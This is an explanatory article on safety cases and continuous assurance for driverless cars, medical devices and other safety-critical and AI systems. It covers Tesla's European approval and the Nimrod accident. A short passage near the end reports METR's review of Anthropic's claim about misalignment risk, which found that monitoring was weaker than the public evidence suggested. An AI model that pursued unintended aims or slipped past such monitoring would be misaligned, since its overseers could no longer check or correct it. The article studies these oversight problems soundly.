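He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later reversed, or in the fixes they made afterwards. This is fairly good news for the company but weak evidence for a safety case, because developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem, and a fault that appears once in a million hours would hardly show up in such figures. The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI and did not limit how much its developers used it.

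Evidence from open-source software is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI projects at 224 organisations. A person other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the typical rate for those written with AI was about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after adjusting for how much each contributor submitted. Among the contributors it calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% at the beginning of 2024, before AI agents could explain a low rate. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without explicit review. Many of these may have been easy tasks that needed little checking.

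A developer of aircraft software can't skip reviews that its certification requires, so changes queue up when engineers produce them faster than reviewers can handle them. If reviewers can handle 100 changes a week and engineers produce 120, more than 1,000 will be waiting after a year. The company then has to hire reviewers, produce fewer changes or argue that some changes need less human attention. That last argument is a claim in the safety case and needs evidence, for instance from a trial in which people check a sample of the changes that an automated reviewer approved.

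### When AI writes both the code and the tests

AI can write tests as quickly as it writes code, but Britto (2026), in *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development*, warns that evidence produced this way may not be independent. If the code, specification and tests all come from the same family of models, or from models given the same misleading document, they may all repeat the same error. Britto, who works at the telecoms company Ericsson, also warns that producing code faster just moves the bottleneck if nobody can work out which evidence still applies.

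Suppose an engineer writes a requirement that a delivery robot must slow down "above 10", without giving a unit. One AI agent assumes kilometres per hour and writes the code. Another agent, built on the same model, makes the same assumption and writes 500 tests. All 500 pass, although the engineer meant metres per second. A person who drives the robot around a yard might find the mistake in a few minutes.

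The effect on a safety case can be large even if shared errors are uncommon. If AI-written code got 1% of requirements wrong and independent tests caught 90% of these mistakes, 0.1% of requirements would have an undetected mistake. If the tests shared the code's misunderstanding in half of the cases, the figure would rise to 0.55%, and adding more tests based on the same understanding would not bring it below 0.5%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good measurements of how often code and tests share errors in safety-critical projects. But Britto cites research in which adding more agent-written tests did little to help AI agents resolve problems in real software projects.

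Using a different model for the tests may help, though models from different companies learn from much of the same public text and may share some misunderstandings. Evidence from outside the process is more convincing. An engineer can write the tests for the most dangerous requirements by hand, a laboratory can measure how far the robot travels before it stops, and another team can derive its own list of hazards. These checks cost more than another batch of generated tests, so it makes sense to reserve them for claims where a shared error could hurt someone.

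The same concern applies to AI reviewers. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI wrote about 90% of the pull requests by the end of the period and reviewed about 84%. Automated review can still catch many ordinary bugs. Before counting it as an independent check, an assessor should ask which model did the review, what it could see, and how many planted mistakes it found.

More broadly, Britto proposes making an agent's permissions depend on the current evidence. An agent might be allowed to prepare a change but not merge it into the product. With stronger evidence, it could merge the change, but a person would still approve the release. If the evidence went out of date, the agent's permissions would shrink automatically. This would at least stop the volume of unchecked work from growing without limit. The proposal is a research agenda, and Britto has not built the system.

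### How often should auditors look again?

An outside auditor can't examine every release either, and doesn't need to examine everything at the same interval. Brundage and colleagues, writing about the most capable general-purpose AI models, propose matching the interval to how quickly each element changes. Their scheme carries over fairly easily to a company that makes driverless cars:

| What changes | When to examine it | Example for driverless cars |
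|---|---|---|
| Governance, safety culture, release gates, incident response | In depth, once or twice a year | Does the release committee reject versions that miss their targets? |
| Training runs, releases, serious incidents | When each one happens | Does the retrained detector have its own test results? |
| Configuration, behaviour in use, patterns of use | Continuously, with automatic alerts | Has the fleet started driving in heavier rain than it did during the tests? |

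A single audit interval for every element works badly because elements change at different rates. Suppose an auditor visits once a year and an element changes at random moments. If it changes once every five years on average, the auditor's last description of it is accurate roughly 91% of the time. If it changes once a year, the figure is about 63%, and if it changes monthly, about 8%. Annual visits are therefore reasonable for a company's safety policy but nearly useless for the settings of a model that the company updates every month.

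Brundage and colleagues would consider how much a change affects risk and how uncertain the auditors are, as well as the speed of change. A braking limit might stay the same for years and still deserve immediate review when it changes, while a weekly change to the colours on the passenger's screen does not. Companies should tell auditors about important changes in advance, and auditors should avoid overreacting to small ones.

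The hard part is deciding which changes are important enough to reopen a finding. Financial auditors have rules of thumb for how large an error must be before it matters, but Brundage and colleagues note that no agreed equivalent exists for changes in an AI system's capabilities. The decision is easier for products with a narrow task. A carmaker and its auditor could agree beforehand that any retraining of the detector, any new city and any increase in top speed will trigger a review. They would still need continuous checks for changes the company didn't make, such as a new kind of scooter on the road.

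## Can a safety case be kept current while the system is in use?

A dynamic safety case, also called a continuous safety case, links claims to live measurements from the system. These can reveal changes that a yearly audit may miss, such as a new kind of scooter becoming popular, which a fleet of driverless cars would encounter every day. If a measurement crosses a threshold that the developer set in advance, the claim reopens, and the developer has to restrict the system, repair it or find new evidence.

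Denney, Pai and Habli introduced the dynamic safety case in 2015, according to Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. Aviation already had a long history of measuring safety performance. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) explains that the new part was connecting the measurements to changes in the safety argument, and adds that current methods give limited guidance on how to do this. Like an ordinary dashboard, a dynamic safety case can show that a detector's accuracy has fallen in heavy rain, but it also records which claim relied on that accuracy and what the company must do about the drop.

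### From a measurement to a reopened claim

Suppose a fleet passes 100,000 pedestrians a week. Its safety case allows the detector to recognise one in 10,000 of them late, meaning less than two seconds before the car would reach them. In this invented example, the link between claim and measurement might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The detector recognises pedestrians early enough for the car to stop |
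| Indicator | Number of late recognitions each week |
| Threshold | 20 a week (the safety case allows an average of 10) |
| Alarm | Software marks the claim as open and sends the recordings to the safety team |
| Immediate response | The fleet drives more slowly wherever the late recognitions occurred |
| Condition for closing the claim | The team finds the cause, corrects it and tests the corrected version |

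The threshold is higher than the permitted average because the weekly number varies by chance. At the permitted rate, the fleet would reach the threshold of 20 about once every five and a half years. If the rate doubled, the alarm would have a 53% chance of going off each week, so the team would probably know within two weeks. A 50% increase would take eight weeks to discover on average. Lowering the threshold to 15 would reduce that to about two weeks, but would cause a false alarm about every 12 weeks.

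The team also needs a way to count late recognitions that doesn't depend on the detector alone. Otherwise the count leaves out pedestrians the detector missed entirely, and those misses are the most dangerous failures. A separate radar can reveal some of these pedestrians, and staff can look for others in a sample of recordings.

While the claim is open, the company can't rely on it to justify normal operation. Slower driving may support a narrower claim in the meantime, because a car needs less time to stop at low speed.

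### Safety performance indicators in UL 4600

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless vehicles, requires measurements of this kind, which it calls safety performance indicators (SPIs). Each SPI compares a metric with a threshold and is linked to a claim in the safety case.

A lagging indicator counts harm or other failures that have already happened, such as collisions. A leading indicator is meant to give warning before a serious loss, for instance by counting how often a backup system had to activate. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. According to Ratiu and colleagues, the standard also highly recommends comparing the predictions from leading indicators with what later happens. A company might find, for example, that hard braking predicts minor collisions well but predicts rare fatal crashes poorly.

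The standard also requires the developer to record which software version each measurement describes and to consider whether an update calls for different indicators. Otherwise, a team might combine a month of data from an old detector with a week from its replacement and miss a sudden decline.

Under UL 4600, a claim no longer holds once its linked indicator breaches its limit, but a claim can also be false while the indicator stays within the limit. For example, the detector could recognise wheelchair users late nearly every time while late recognitions remained rare overall.

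Developers therefore need a systematic way to choose indicators. In one method, by Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, developers start from the defeaters, the stated reasons to doubt a claim, and work out which could become apparent in operation. For the claim about pedestrians, a defeater might be that a worn camera lens makes people harder to recognise, so developers could measure image sharpness as well as late recognitions.

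An alternative to reopening a claim at a fixed point is to adjust confidence in it gradually. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) does this with indicators from the running system. Subjective logic divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. In its usual form, with *r* observations for the claim and *s* against it, they are:

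belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2); disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2); uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2)

Eight favourable observations and none against give a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. With 98 favourable and none against, belief is 0.98 and uncertainty 0.02. The developer still has to decide what counts as a relevant observation, since 98 drives on dry afternoons are weak evidence about driving on a wet night. It also has to decide in advance how low confidence may fall before it restricts the fleet.

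### Regenerating the argument for a nuclear robot

In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose a Continuous Assurance Framework that covers design, operation and later changes. They have built part of the design stage and illustrate it with a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation. The robot slows down when radiation exceeds one limit and stops when it exceeds a second.

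Engineers model the robot mathematically and list the properties it should have. A program called PRISM then calculates, for example, how likely the robot is to finish its patrol without entering a forbidden zone. Whenever an engineer saves the file of properties, a plugin runs PRISM again and writes a new argument in Goal Structuring Notation, with a sub-goal for each property and PRISM's result as the evidence. This prevents an engineer from changing a requirement and leaving the old result in the safety case. As described, however, the plugin responds to changes in the properties file, so an engineer who edits only the robot's model may have to start the process by hand.

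Regeneration keeps the argument consistent with the formulas, but someone still has to check that each formula matches its claim. In the robot example, one property is supposed to guarantee that warning-level radiation always puts the robot into its slower "Caution" mode, but the formula requires only that the robot is in Caution mode at that radiation level at least once. A robot that slowed down for the first warning and ignored the second would satisfy it. A check in another tool covers the robot's response to every radiation reading, but engineers have to link the results to the argument manually.

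The operating stage has been designed but not built. Monitors would reopen a claim if an assumption failed or if confidence fell below a set level, such as 0.95. After a change, engineers would sort claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then decide what to redo first based on safety and the estimated cost of new evidence. Abeywickrama and colleagues leave the monitors and learned components to future work. Learned components will be hard to add because PRISM can exhaustively check a model of a three-mode controller, but nobody can write a comparable model of everything a camera might encounter.

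### Automatic go or no-go decisions

Xiaofei Zhao's AAAI 2026 paper, *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, presents the Composable Assurance Framework, a separate project with a similar name. The framework turns each safety result into a machine-readable record, and an automated policy compares the records with its limits to decide "go" or "no-go". Like other release gates that check evidence records, the framework can block a version before release. It also keeps checking the policy while the system is in use.

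The demonstration is a chatbot that answers questions from a collection of documents. The policy requires that fewer than 3% of the chatbot's answers contain factual errors. The error rate is 2% at first, but after several weeks an automated check of 1,000 answers finds errors in 5%. The software alerts the engineer on call and, because the rate is also above a second limit of 4%, replaces the chatbot with the previous version.

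Returning to the previous version may not solve the problem. Zhao suggests that the error rate rose because users had begun asking about topics the documents covered poorly. If so, the previous version would probably do no better, and could do worse if its documents were older. Returning to an earlier version is a good response to a bad update, but a change in the outside world may call for a different response, such as refusing questions on the new topics. An automated policy therefore needs to distinguish the two causes or choose a response that is safe for both.

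The framework can also estimate the effect of a change without repeating every test. In the example, the developer combines 8,000 documents that are 95% accurate with 2,000 that are 80% accurate. The weighted average is 92%:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92

If the two original figures are right, this is a sound estimate of the documents' accuracy, but a poor one of the chatbot's, because people may ask mainly about the new documents. If nine questions in ten drew on them, the average accuracy of the documents behind the answers would be 81.5%, and the developer would still have to test the answers themselves.

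Some properties are hard to measure, so Zhao suggests the policy could also require a signed review by an expert. The chatbot is a proof of concept, and the paper reports no use of the framework on a regulated product.

### AssuranceOps and the question of control

DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, calls its version of the idea AssuranceOps. The name comes from MLOps, the practices teams use to train, release and monitor machine-learning models. Under AssuranceOps, a team reviews the safety case whenever the system changes, a problem appears or new evidence affects confidence in a claim.

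DNV's *AssuranceOps* gives the example of a ship that uses a camera to detect obstacles. The claim is that the ship can navigate safely when visibility drops, which depends on both the vision model and the navigation system coping with fog. Evidence could come from simulations, robustness tests and monitoring logs. If the camera gradually deteriorated or the ship started using a new port, the team would reconsider the claim even though the model had not changed.

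DNV is recommending how companies should work, not reporting a trial. It gives no threshold for the foggy ship and no evidence that the method would prevent accidents. It also sells assurance services, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The example is still useful because it includes the crew, who may rely on the automation in ways that the designers did not expect and that a measure of the camera's accuracy would not reveal.

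Developers also have to decide whether the safety case should be able to control the system. *ACCESS* (2024), an engineering method for safety-critical systems, evaluates the safety case automatically during operation but does not let the evaluation control the system. The system receives the result and can use it to return to a safe state. This separation is sensible for a car, because an emergency brake has to react in a fraction of a second, while engineers may need days to decide whether a pattern of late recognitions has undermined a claim in the safety case.

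None of these publications reports use on a regulated product. Waymo's release criteria cover problems in its operating fleet, but senior staff weigh the results, and no claim is reopened automatically.

### What must manufacturers report?

Companies choose most of their own indicators, but the law requires them to tell regulators about certain events. UN Regulation No. 185 on driverless vehicles, which is not yet in force, includes in-service monitoring and reporting. Consumer Reports describes three kinds of report in the draft of its companion, GTR 26:

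- prompt notification of critical occurrences;
- short-term reports on significant and critical occurrences;
- periodic reports on broader trends.

The definitions determine how useful these reports will be. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, objected that the draft's thresholds were too broad. An injury that needs "medical attention" could include one treated with a bandage bought at a pharmacy, and a car that needs towing may only have a damaged sensor. The group asked for the thresholds already used in American crash reports, partly to avoid reporting the same event twice.

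That is a reasonable objection to urgent notification of every minor event, since trivial reports can delay attention to serious ones, but a weaker objection to counting minor events in the periodic reports. If ten cars a month needed towing after low-speed contact with the same type of kerb, the pattern might reveal a detection problem before anyone was injured.

Consumer Reports also wants manufacturers to report the miles driven with the system engaged. Ten crashes in 1 million miles is a crash rate 100 times higher than ten in 100 million miles. The group also wants them to report whether the car was outside its operating domain, whether a system had failed and whether anyone was assisting the car remotely. These details would help engineers connect a crash to a particular claim.

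The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026), whose members include the state officials responsible for vehicles and licences, went further and asked for periodic updates to the safety case based on operating data, and for an international database of incidents. The database could reveal a problem that each country had encountered only once, if everyone used the same definitions.

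The UN drafting group had settled guidance on report templates and safety performance indicators, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of papers from the group's spring 2026 meeting. It was still preparing examples of reportable occurrences and ways to measure driving outside the operating domain. It also listed in-service monitoring among the existing provisions that need amendment or improvement.

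A separate NHTSA order covers crash reports in the United States. As amended in June 2025, it gave companies five days to report the most serious crashes involving automated driving. In 2026 NHTSA asked for permission to keep collecting the reports for another three years, with streamlined requirements.

Medical device makers have more established duties, with these main deadlines:

| Where | Event | Deadline after the maker becomes aware |
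|---|---|---|
| EU | Serious threat to public health | 2 days |
| EU | Death or unexpected serious deterioration in someone's health | 10 days |
| EU | Other serious incidents | 15 days |
| US | Event that requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health | 5 working days |
| US | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again | 30 days |

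The EU deadlines are upper limits, and the maker must report sooner if it can. It must also report when a link between the device and the harm is reasonably possible, without waiting for proof.

EU device law also imposes a duty that resembles a leading indicator. Makers must report a statistically significant increase in non-serious incidents, or in expected side effects, if it could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks. They must explain in advance how they will detect such an increase. For software that analyses scans, a maker could track complaints about missed findings and set a threshold before release. This might reveal a gradual decline in performance that would not be visible from individual complaints.

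But a maker can report only what it learns about. If the software misses a tumour and the radiologist misses it too, perhaps nobody will connect the later diagnosis with the software. A hospital would have to compare old scans with later diagnoses to find such cases, and that could take years.

### What can monitoring miss?

Lagging indicators give little warning of rare harms. Suppose a car's safety case allows one death per 100 million hours of driving, and an update raises the rate to one per 10 million. A fleet that drives 12 million hours a year would still have a 30% chance of completing the year without a death, even though the safety case's claim was false. Detecting that a rare failure has become somewhat more common takes as much exposure as showing that it was rare in the first place.

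Leading indicators provide faster information only if minor events have the same causes as serious ones. For example, a detector might handle people walking across the road so well that near misses with them become rare, yet fail to recognise someone lying in the road. Counting those near misses would not reveal this failure.

New hazards are harder still, because nobody has set a threshold for them. Ratiu and colleagues propose "meta-SPIs", indicators of whether the other indicators work. One tracks losses that occur without any earlier breach lower down in the safety case. Such a loss means the existing indicators failed to give warning, so the team has to add new ones. Another tracks whether breaches continue after a correction. Ratiu and colleagues describe this as initial work and have not yet validated it.

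Even a correct alarm is useful only if someone acts on it. With 200 indicators, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm in any week, a team would receive an average of two false alarms a week. If each took an engineer three days to investigate, false alarms alone would occupy more than one full-time engineer. Another meta-SPI therefore tracks whether the same indicator is breached repeatedly before engineers have finished analysing the first breach. Ratiu and colleagues treat this as a sign that the safety team is overloaded and that the company must take immediate precautions, up to grounding the fleet.

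A company could reduce the number of alarms by relaxing its thresholds, which is sometimes justified because the original threshold was too sensitive. As with the limits in a release gate, someone independent should approve the change after seeing the results under both the old and new thresholds.

### Who bears the risk?

If a developer discovers a hazard only after release, the public has already been exposed to it. Drivers and passengers may have agreed to use the system, but a pedestrian who encounters a driverless car has not. If the first sign of the hazard is an injury, the developer learns of it too late to protect the injured person.

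The size of the fleet affects how many more people are hurt between the first injury and the company's response. Suppose a new hazard injures one person per 500,000 hours of driving, and the company takes ten days to respond after the first injury. In those ten days, a fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would drive 1 million hours and injure two more people on average. A fleet of 100 cars would drive only 10,000 hours and injure 0.02 more people on average. This is a good argument for starting with a small fleet and being able to restrict it remotely within hours.

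The argument for accepting some of this risk is that no evidence gathered before release can cover an open environment. Test images from this year do not include next year's scooters, and people may change how they cross the road once they get used to driverless cars. More testing would find some further hazards, but if the cars are already safer than human drivers, it would also delay that benefit.

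This argument supports monitoring in addition to testing before release, but it doesn't excuse developers for missing hazards they could reasonably have found earlier. Simulator tests, for example, revealed SMIRK's trouble with the construction worker without putting any pedestrian in danger. The developer could not, however, have tested the car with a scooter that did not yet exist. Before release, an assessor can ask which hazards the developer had no practical way to test for, how many people each could affect before an alarm, and whether the developer has rehearsed restricting the fleet.

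## Do safety cases make systems safer?

The people who write a safety case usually work for the organisation seeking approval, and they often start after most of the design is finished. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that this invites confirmation bias. People whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that it is, and stop when they have enough to fill the document. She would rather engineers looked for ways the system could cause harm. The best-known example of the problem is the loss of a British military aircraft.

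### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The government asked the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. Fuel had most probably escaped and ignited on a very hot air duct. The duct had been a danger for decades, and the Ministry of Defence's recent safety case should have revealed that danger.

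BAE Systems, a ministry project team and the defence company QinetiQ had worked on that safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", without making this clear to the ministry. The ministry's team then classed the risk of a fire from the duct as tolerable. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported BAE's work without having read its reports. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. This assumption, he argued, had made the safety case a paperwork exercise.

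The accident is strong evidence that a safety case can fail completely, even with an independent adviser. It doesn't show that the aircraft would have been safer without one, since the duct was much older than the safety case. But a bad safety case can do harm if it persuades people to stop looking for hazards. Haddon-Cave wanted shorter documents, written by people who knew the aircraft, and proposed calling them "risk cases". The ministry considered and rejected risk cases, according to Feakins and colleagues.

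### Looking for reasons to doubt

One way to address confirmation bias is to make doubt part of the method. In 2020, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, computer scientists who specialise in critical systems, introduced Assurance 2.0, which does this by relying on defeaters, or stated reasons for doubt.

Safety case writers build their argument from a few standard kinds of step, such as dividing a claim into parts, and justify each step in writing. The lower claims must, as far as possible, guarantee the one above, so that a reviewer can attach any doubt to a particular statement. Each doubt, called a defeater, needs an answer with its own evidence. If the writers can refute the defeater, it stays in the record with the answer for later reviewers. If they can't, they have to change the system, narrow the claim, or explain why the remaining doubt is small enough to accept.

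Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how well the evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. One measure they discuss, for evidence *E* and claim *C*, is:

log [P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*)]

The measure is zero if the evidence is equally likely either way. The belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" shows why the measure is useful. In an example with invented numbers, the acceptable rate of fatal fires is one per 10 million flying hours, the real rate might be one per 500,000, and the fleet has flown 400,000 hours without a fatal fire. The chance of such a record is 96% at the acceptable rate and 45% at the higher one. An assessor who initially thought the two rates equally likely would now be 68% confident in the acceptable one.

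A reviewer then adds a defeater, pointing out that most of those hours came before crews began refuelling in mid-air. If only 100,000 hours came afterwards, the record from those hours would have a 99% chance of occurring at the acceptable rate and an 82% chance at the higher one. Three decades of flying are therefore very weak evidence about this hazard, and the assessor's confidence falls to 55%. The measure (using natural logarithms) falls from 0.76 to 0.19.

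The team might answer that insulation covers the duct. The reviewer would ask someone to inspect it, and if they found gaps, the defeater would stand. The team could then shut off the hot air during refuelling, but it would need evidence that no fuel could still be in the compartment when the air came back on.

How well this method works depends on who looks for the defeaters. Authors can fill a safety case with weak objections that they know how to answer. QinetiQ's approval would have been just as worthless if the safety case had used a better notation. It therefore makes sense to assign one reviewer to write the strongest argument against approval, with enough time and access to the engineers. The organisation can also test that reviewer by planting errors in the safety case, as it might test the people who sign off its releases.

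### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

Nobody has shown by measurement that safety cases make systems safer. Governments can't easily assign oil platforms to safety cases at random, and they have often introduced safety cases along with other reforms. After Piper Alpha, for example, Britain also moved offshore safety to a different regulator, so a later fall in accidents could have had several causes.

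Disasters are also too rare to show quickly whether safety cases prevent them. Suppose a country has one major offshore disaster every 20 years on average, and safety cases halve that rate. The chance of going 20 years without a disaster would rise only from 37% to 61%, so 20 years without one would be weak evidence that the safety cases had worked.

Researchers have mostly studied what practitioners believe and how safety cases go wrong. In a 2017 report for NASA, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. They identified seven benefits claimed for assurance cases and set out evidence for and against each. The report helps show how safety cases might help, but it doesn't measure how much they do.

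*Should Healthcare Providers Do Safety Cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviewed safety case practice in six British industries. It suggested that hospitals might benefit more from using safety cases to set out their risks than from using them to prove to a regulator that those risks were acceptable. It also reported criticism that safety cases had sometimes encouraged box-ticking and made safety management worse.

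There is some evidence that reviewers can find flaws in written safety arguments. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) draws on a survey of fallacies in real safety arguments. A reviewer could hardly have found these if the engineers had not written down their reasoning. But the work did not include a second group of reviewers who received the same evidence in another format, so it doesn't show that a safety case helps more than, say, a well-organised test report.

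Graydon and Holloway (2017) examined proposed methods for quantifying confidence in a safety case and showed that they could produce implausible results. The methods' inventors had usually supported them with an example in which the answer looked sensible, rather than with a controlled experiment or a study of past systems.

Defenders of safety cases point to problems that people found and fixed while writing them, such as missing shutdown valves, which one oil company spent about £6 million putting right. They can also fairly say that other methods have not been proven to work either. Rushby has observed that airliner software has an excellent safety record under the established standards, but that nobody knows exactly why those standards work. This is a good reason not to demand more proof from safety cases than from other methods, but it is not evidence that safety cases work.

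A fairly small experiment could measure whether safety cases help reviewers. Researchers could plant 20 faults in the evidence for a braking system, present it to half the reviewers as a safety case and to the rest as a list of requirements with test results, and count the faults each group finds. If one format raised the detection rate from 50% to 60%, an experiment with 20 reviewers in each group would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming the reviewers were similarly skilled. It would need more reviewers if their skills varied widely. The experiment would test one of the main ways safety cases are supposed to prevent accidents, but it would not settle whether they do prevent them.

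### Tesla's approval in Europe

Even a good safety case is hard for the public to trust if only the company and the regulator can examine it. In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and changes lanes while a driver supervises. The approval combined UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver-assistance systems, with an exemption under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, according to EVXL's *Dutch Minister Backs RDW On Tesla FSD* (2026). Article 39 is for new technology that conflicts with existing rules, and the manufacturer must show that the technology is at least as safe as those rules require.

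Tesla has published part of its argument in *Article 39*, an online summary of what it calls the "overall safety case". The summary reports that Tesla's engineering fleet drove more than 793,000 miles in eight European countries without a collision caused by the system. Tesla says, according to the website techyes, that the average American driver covers about 660,000 miles between major collisions. The European record is therefore limited evidence of safety, because a driver with that average would have a 30% chance of covering the same distance without a major collision.

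Tesla also reports that cars using the system in North America have 40% to 69% fewer major collisions than manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on road type. The company acknowledges that its fleet-wide comparisons do not control for weather, traffic density or time of day, and do not establish cause. These limitations are serious because owners may switch the system on mainly when driving is easy.

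Seven traffic-safety researchers examined Tesla's European studies of Full Self-Driving for a Reuters report, published in Claims Journal as *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026). They objected that Tesla had compared its professional drivers using the system with ordinary owners driving manually. The sample was also too small to compare crash rates, so Tesla used substitutes such as hard braking, honking and turn-signal use. The researchers thought hard braking could be informative but honking and turn-signal use were poor signs of danger. All seven said the research provided no evidence that the system prevents fatal crashes.

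The regulator, RDW, says it has better evidence. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 18 months of assessment, over 1,000 of its own test runs and data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe. RDW checked how Tesla collected its data, had its own experts review the statistics, and compared cars using the system with recent Teslas without it. It also increased the required reporting from once a year to once a month. By June, nearly 40,000 Dutch cars had driven about 24 million kilometres "without any relevant incidents".

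That description covers the amount of testing but not the results or the pass marks. RDW also does not say what counts as a relevant incident. At the American death rate that RAND used, drivers would cause an average of 0.16 deaths over 24 million kilometres, so the Dutch record provides almost no evidence about fatal crashes.

After obtaining emails through a public-records request, Kirkham and Mannes (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret*, that Tesla had pressed RDW since late 2024 to keep review documents secret. Tesla argued that publication would expose its commercial secrets. In April 2025 it asked RDW to confirm that it would "never" release a particular document, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Asked The Dutch To Promise Its FSD Data Would Never Go* (2026). RDW says it made its own decision to withhold the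 information to protect Tesla's secrets. Regulators in six other European countries, including Germany, Denmark and Norway, are also refusing to release their data.

Manufacturers need some confidentiality, because they might tell a regulator less about their software's weaknesses if competitors could read it. RDW also says the law on vehicle approval limits what it can publish. But European experts in vehicle-safety law told Kirkham and Mannes that RDW was withholding far too much. Oliver Carsten, a professor of transport safety at the University of Leeds, thinks publishing the tests and analysis would be in the public interest. RDW's general manager told Reuters, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively", according to ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*.

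Trust is harder to justify when the company has influenced the review. Reuters found that Tesla repeatedly tried to make the Dutch examination less intensive and had some success in setting its terms and methods, according to Claims Journal. The Dutch regulator, RDW, replied that it assesses all manufacturers independently and that contact with them is routine. It also denies that Tesla misled it with exaggerated American safety statistics, and says it didn't rely on those statistics. These claims may be true, but outsiders can't check them without seeing the evidence.

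The secrecy matters beyond the Netherlands because other countries are relying heavily on the Dutch research. In April the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, sent RDW nine detailed questions and asked the European Commission to pause the approval process until the questions had public answers, EVXL reports. By October seven other EU countries had approved the system. France has said it will not, because of concerns about speeding and inadequate checks on the driver's attention, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla FSD Hurdles in China & Secrecy in Europe* (2026). EU member states may vote on 15 December on whether to approve the system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

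Outsiders can check some safety claims, such as those about speeding. One exemption Tesla requested would let the car exceed the detected speed limit to suit the surrounding traffic. The company defended this with 708 samples of European driving and reported that the car almost never went faster than the fastest vehicle around it. That shows that the car follows traffic, but not that following speeding traffic is safe for a pedestrian. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in November RDW approved Tesla's request to lower the maximum excess from 50% to 10%. On a 50 km/h road, this lowered the cap from 75 km/h to 55 km/h. Outsiders would find it much harder to challenge a hidden assumption in the crash statistics.

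This secrecy also occurs without safety cases or approval before sale. In the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars, the regulator asked Tesla 21 questions about its driverless Cybercab. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of Tesla's reply contained no information. Waymo and Aurora publish much more about their reasoning, but not their numerical targets.

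Regulators could protect trade secrets and still publish the claims, test methods, sample sizes, pass marks and failure counts. The FDA already publishes summaries of its decisions on many medical devices. For Tesla, a useful summary would include how often the system failed in RDW's own tests and how often the driver had to take over, neither of which would help a competitor copy the software.

### Safety cases for general-purpose AI

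Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks for general-purpose AI models. Feakins and colleagues object that the research behind this approach uses the term but leaves out much of the method. Safety engineers first identify hazards, decide how much risk is acceptable and work out how to control it, and the safety case reports the result. The AI literature concentrates on tests before release and sometimes proposes separate cases for separate stages, such as pretraining, although decisions at one stage affect the others. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of AI more widely in *Unsafe at any AUC*, arguing that good benchmark scores describe a component, but accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. Both criticisms are persuasive about the neglect of hazard analysis and organisations, but engineers still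 have little accident history from which to work out how a deceptive model would cause harm.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined one such argument in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (20 October 2026). Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and not because of safeguards or alignment training. It judged the risk report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence. Examples withheld from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The claim may therefore have been right without the argument for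 it being sound, which matters because an argument that rests on limited capabilities will stop working as the models improve.

### Prescriptive standards and liability

A regulator that doubts the value of safety cases can instead write detailed rules, or leave companies to pay for the harm they cause. Each approach catches different problems:

| Approach | What it catches well | What it tends to miss |
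|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive standard | Known hazards with a clear test, such as exceeding a speed limit | New hazards, and dangerous combinations of parts that each comply |
| Safety case | Hazards particular to one product and its setting, and gaps between claims and evidence | Hazards its authors overlook or play down, if reviewers don't challenge them |
| Liability | Harm that regulators failed to prevent, and evidence that a company kept private | Harm that nobody can trace to the product, and near misses |

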